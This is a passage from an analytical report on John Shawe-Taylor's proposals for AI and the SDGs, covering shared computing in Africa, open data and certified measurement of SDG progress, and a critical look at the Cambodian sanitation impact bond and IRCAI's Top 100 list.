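
Shawe-Taylor's own remedies focus mostly on people. He praised African networks to Synced, including Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa, both of which bring researchers together to learn from one another. This fits the chapter's later argument that local people should help define the problem.

Another suggestion, from UNDP, is that neighbouring countries pool their money for computing power, data and models, and treat them as regional public goods. Its examples include a research cloud for all of South-East Asia and a joint South Asian project to build models in local languages. Sharing makes sense because few universities in poor countries could buy a large cluster of chips or keep it in use all year.

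A small test of the idea is about to begin in Africa. Britain is helping to pay for a cluster at the University of Cape Town as part of a programme it runs with the IDRC. The British government calls it the continent's first dedicated AI cluster for the public sector.

The two approaches depend on each other. Trained researchers can't do much without computers, and Kim argued that nobody can sustain a computing centre in Africa without clear uses for it. Shawe-Taylor's remedies would help provide those uses, and the economical methods he prefers would let more teams share the same machines. Shared computing would also help with the cost of large individual runs, which his focus on fewer attempts does not reduce.

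He does not appear to have endorsed any of these schemes. The closest he came was telling Synced that the African network might give researchers "potentially computers", which sounds more like equipment for its members than a public facility.

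## Why does he want open data and a shared way to measure progress?

Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors want open data and a shared way to measure progress because they think people will pay for progress on the SDGs only if they can trust the evidence for it. They argue this in their manifesto, a short chapter in *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023), edited by Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi and published by UNESCO with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. His co-authors are Davor Orlič of IRCAI and Daniel Miodovnik, who advises IRCAI and is a director at Social Finance, which designs impact bonds.

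Shawe-Taylor and colleagues call for "a robust system for measuring and certifying" progress on the SDG indicators. Where possible, it would also show which actions caused a change, for better or worse.

### Why investors need to trust the results

The authors first argue that many investors would accept a lower or slower return if they could be sure that their money was furthering the goals. Investors can check fairly easily whether a company is involved in tobacco or sweatshops, but it is much harder to show that a company consistently contributes to sustainable development. The authors cite a 2020 study by West and colleagues, who found that accepted methods of calculating carbon credits exaggerated how much deforestation some projects in the Brazilian Amazon had prevented.

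They think such problems come from a conflict of interest, because the people who produce the data and ratings may profit from a good result. If exaggerated claims keep being exposed, investors and the public may give up on the effort. Honest companies could suffer too, since they would have no trusted way to answer false rumours about their record.

The authors give good reasons to distrust existing ratings, but much weaker evidence that a great deal of money is waiting for better ones. They write that investors have committed US$89 trillion to investments "targeting SDG outcomes". The figure comes from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors. It is the combined assets of all PRI's signatories, whether or not those assets had anything to do with the SDGs. In *Become an asset owner signatory*, PRI asks pension funds and similar bodies for their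 total gross assets at market value, so a fund with $50 billion that put $100 million into clean water would add $50 billion to the total.

This mistake is awkward because the chapter is about unreliable claims. The total had grown to US$139.6 trillion by March 2025, according to PRI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), but that doesn't show a rise in spending on the SDGs either. In *Global Responsible Investment Trends* (2025), PRI found that most senior leaders justified responsible investment by its long-term value and its help in managing risk. Many of them may want good returns as much as other investors do.

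### The Cambodian sanitation bond

The paper's main example of measurement attracting money is an impact bond for rural toilets in Cambodia, which Miodovnik's employer designed. The Stone Family Foundation, a charitable funder, paid in advance for the work of iDE, a non-profit that trains local businesses to make and sell latrines. USAID, the American government's aid agency, agreed to repay the foundation for each village that became "open defecation free", which in Cambodia means that at least 85% of households own a toilet and the rest share one.

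The bond began in November 2019 with a target of 1,600 villages in six provinces. When the authors wrote, USAID had paid $3,125,000 for 500 villages, or $6,250 each. At that price, 1,600 villages would cost $10 million. The authors give the limit as £10 million in one place, but the pound sign must be a slip, since USAID's *Cambodia Rural Sanitation Development Impact Bond* puts it at $9.99 million.

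The bond beat its target. By June 2023, 1,780 villages had claimed the new status and USAID had repaid the foundation $10 million, according to iDE's *World's first sanitation development impact bond concludes successfully* (2023). According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, USAID paid for at most 1,600 villages, so the other 180 cost it nothing extra.

Social Finance's *Bringing safe sanitation to rural Cambodia* confirms that payment depended on how many villages claimed the status. The partners compared iDE's own data with government records of villages that had declared it. Official checks took longer. iDE's report on the wider programme, *Cambodia Sanitation Marketing Scale-Up 3 (SMSU3)*, counts 1,867 claims by November 2022. The government had verified 1,225 of them, about two-thirds. iDE had received its money in advance, but its backer was waiting to be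 repaid while iDE helped to produce the evidence. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that the authors warn about.

Some claims may also have rested on inaccurate answers from households. iDE estimated that about 9% of the households that said they shared a toilet probably didn't, because they named one that was far away or belonged to someone outside the family. The partners' totals also differ, with iDE announcing improved sanitation for 500,000 households and USAID counting 350,000. Outside researchers can't easily settle such differences. GO Lab, an Oxford centre that keeps a database of impact bonds, relies mostly on information that projects volunteer and warns that it does not check all of it. These problems support the authors' call for common definitions and independent certification.

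### Would the villages have improved anyway?

Many of them probably would have, at least eventually. According to Social Finance, toilet ownership had already risen from 29% in 2009 to 73% in 2019, more than four percentage points a year. It then reached 88% by late 2022, a rise of about five points a year if the figures cover the same places. Businesses outside iDE's programme were also selling nearly three latrines in the area for every one sold within the programme. By April 2025, 19 of Cambodia's provinces, including the capital, had declared themselves open defecation free, according to *Oddar Meanchey Province Achieves ODF Status* (Phal, 2025), and 13 of these were outside the six provinces covered by the bond.

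Some evidence also suggests that the programme helped. The first three provinces to make the declaration were among the six. The households still without toilets in 2019 were generally harder to reach. Between 2018 and 2022, toilet ownership rose by 33 percentage points among poor households and 18 among others. iDE attributes part of this to the discounts it offered poor families.

The bond probably sped up a change that was already under way. Nobody can say by how much, because payment did not depend on a comparison with similar villages outside the programme. USAID paid the same for a village that iDE had transformed as for one that was about to qualify on its own. A fair comparison was possible for at least part of the work, since iDE ran a randomized trial of discounts for households at risk from climate hazards and found that the discounts made a sale 32% more likely.

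The paper does not describe any use of AI in the bond. iDE relied on household surveys, sales records and village claims. The example offers some support for paying by results, but none for the idea that AI is needed to measure them.

### Open data and the view from space

Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors want to use AI to measure conditions over large areas and to help work out what caused a change. Both uses require data that people trust, so they turn to open science, the movement to make research and its data available for anyone to use and check. If a company said it had cleaned up a lake, a local university could download the measurements and repeat the analysis.

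Open data can still be inaccurate, so Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors also want independent certification. They would model it on Fairtrade, which lets companies use its label after an outside body, FLOCERT, has checked their farms and suppliers. They think certification would be simpler for satellite data than for a supply chain.

The lake example comes from Aidan O'Sullivan, who used AI to estimate water quality from satellite images. The method works roughly like this:

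1. A satellite records how much light a lake reflects at several wavelengths, some of them invisible to people. Algae and mud change the pattern.
2. People take water samples from a number of lakes and test them. These are the ground-truth data.
3. Researchers match each sample with the satellite's reading for the same place and use the pairs to train an AI system.
4. The system then estimates water quality in lakes that nobody has sampled.

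This could save a lot of fieldwork, especially in countries with many lakes and few laboratories. The authors say the method can assess lakes "anywhere in the world", but they give no error rates and accept that researchers may need to refine it to show how accurate it is in a particular case. A system trained mostly on clear European lakes could misjudge a muddy tropical one, which is another reason to collect samples locally. Satellites also cannot detect every danger, since some bacteria and dissolved poisons barely change the colour of water.

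### Digital twins and the question of cause

A satellite might show that a lake has become cleaner, but not why. To find out why, the authors propose using digital twins, computer models detailed enough to simulate "what if" scenarios.

Suppose pollution in a lake falls from 100 units to 60 after a town opens a sewage plant, while rainfall and farming also change. Researchers build a digital twin of the lake, check that it reproduces past measurements, and run it again without the plant. If pollution in the model falls only to 85, they would attribute 25 units of the drop to the plant and 15 to the other changes.

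A twin of rural Cambodia could in principle estimate how many villages would have qualified without the bond. But nobody can observe a world without the plant or the bond, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and two careful teams might divide the credit differently. If a payment depended on the estimate, each side would have a reason to prefer the model that suited it. The authors say the technology is not yet mature enough. For many programmes, a comparison group would be cheaper and more convincing.

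### Four barriers

The authors expect four main obstacles and offer at least a partial reply to each.

| Barrier | What the authors propose |
|---|---|
| People lack shared, trusted definitions of results | Start from the UN's indicators and build agreement through technical and public discussion |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for building the system or paying for it | Seek money from many sources, for work ranging from open competitions to very small research projects |
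| Data collection may intrude on people's privacy | Work with the communities affected and follow UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| Someone has to approve the definitions and the AI | Agree on open procedures and an accounting framework for audits, with UN bodies in the lead and centres such as IRCAI giving technical help |

They would start with one or a few SDGs on which opinions are less divided, and use existing tools where possible. This is sensible because a small trial would expose mistakes before much money depended on the results. They do not say which goals should come first.

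The replies on funding and governance are weaker. The authors openly leave undecided where the money would come from. They also want a consensus broad enough that no group can discredit the method, but a company that expects a poor score could then hold up the agreement. UN leadership may not solve this. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Bridging the Gap* says that global institutions are good at setting norms but generally cannot enforce them.

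### What became of the research network?

The chapter suggests piloting the partnership through a worldwide network of AI research centres. Such a network already existed by the time the chapter came out. IRCAI (2022) launched NAIXUS, its network of centres working on AI and sustainable development, at an online event on 4 May 2022, where Shawe-Taylor spoke. It began with more than 30 partners, according to de Miguel's *NAIXUS launch* (2022).

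African members of NAIXUS met at Deep Learning Indaba in 2023. IRCAI's *In person meeting of the African members of the NAIXUS network* lists continued collaboration, research papers, advocacy and better access to data among the outcomes. In slides from March 2025, IRCAI still listed NAIXUS as an activity, along with "Global Ground Truth" and "SDG Observatories", whose names recall the manifesto's ideas. It also listed a UNESCO report on open data for the SDGs.

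The network has lasted, but it does not appear to have produced a system for certifying progress on any SDG. Its stated emphasis is also different. In *Global Network of AI Excellence Centers in AI and Sustainable Development*, IRCAI says it wants to connect with researchers in the global South and promote European values in AI. This is in tension with the manifesto's requirement that local people help define the problem.

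### Would better measurement change anything?

Letouzé, Oliver and colleagues (2023) challenge much of the manifesto's reasoning in the chapter printed directly after it, *AI for the SDGs—and Beyond?* They accept that AI can fill gaps in the data, and they give examples for 16 of the 17 goals. But they think the main obstacles are incentives and power, which better data won't fix. Some leaders have little reason to act on evidence that threatens their interests, and may use a shortage of data as an excuse for failure.

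Their organisations, Data-Pop Alliance and ELLIS Alicante, helped to found NAIXUS, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Global Network of AI Excellence Centres in Sustainable Development* (2022), so they are not hostile outsiders.

Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors have an answer to this criticism: an impact bond changes incentives as well as information, because the investor loses money if the programme fails. The Cambodian case only partly supports this answer. The authors hoped to attract trillions from commercial investors, but the investor in Cambodia was a charitable foundation that had already been supporting iDE with grants, and the final payer was a government agency.

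Paying for an indicator can also distort the work. USAID paid no more for a village far from the threshold than for one close to it, which rewarded iDE for finishing villages that were nearly there rather than starting with the worst-served. iDE's local government partnerships team worked in communes where toilet ownership had already reached 85%. This was a reasonable way to complete the job, and iDE also sold toilets in other places.

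Owning a toilet also doesn't guarantee safe sanitation. iDE sold a second pit that lets a family leave waste to break down for two years before removing it. None of the 46 households that had emptied a pit had waited that long, so a village could meet the bond's standard while its residents were still handling dangerous waste.

Open data brings a separate risk, which the manifesto does not address. Anyone may use it, but people with more computers and trained staff can do more with it. A foreign company could build a product from measurements that villagers collected and sell it to their government. In *Democratizing AI for the Public Good*, Gimpel, Brumund and colleagues warn of "digital extractivism" as one result of such imbalances. Letouzé and colleagues point out that companies also control much of the most useful data and are often reluctant to share it. Poorer communities could give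 away their data while richer organisations keep theirs private.

The authors say that companies and charities "detached from the day-to-day experiences of people" should not decide what counts as a result. iDE's work in Cambodia shows how hard this is in practice. In areas close to the target, 72% of people without a toilet told iDE that their main reason for not having one was that they preferred to share, and only 12% mentioned money. iDE concluded that it needed to change this preference, though the villagers might have defined success differently.

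### Does the Global Top 100 meet the manifesto's standard?

IRCAI can apply the manifesto's ideas itself through its Top 100 list. It announced the third edition in *Top 100* (2026), published on 10 February. IRCAI said the latest entries showed "clearer evidence of impact across all 17 SDGs".

The selection process has moved somewhat closer to the manifesto. In a letter about the evaluation, IRCAI said its revised framework placed more emphasis on how projects measure progress on the SDGs. Reviewers could judge a project's effect through key performance indicators, but they could also give credit for the systems it provided, so it seems a project did not have to show that any indicator had improved.

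Some entrants could not have shown this yet, because IRCAI (2025) invited entries from projects at every stage, including early prototypes. Orlič described the selected projects as "ready to make measurable impact", which is a prediction. IRCAI also said that 66% of the projects chosen in 2022 had contributed new datasets, but it did not say whether these were open or certified.

The Top 100 is best understood as an expert panel's choice of promising work. To meet the manifesto's standard, IRCAI would need to publish each project's starting point, the change in a named indicator, an independent check and some evidence that the project caused the change. Instead, IRCAI offers selected projects a certificate and a digital badge for publicity. A company could easily present these as proof of results, which is close to the "greenwashing" that the authors want to stop.

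The authors were not strict about the difference themselves. Their "very encouraging reports" include a Top 100 submission on using satellite images to detect carbon emissions in Zambia's forests. In the passage they quote, the team describes the data it intended to collect and the analysis it planned, but gives no results.
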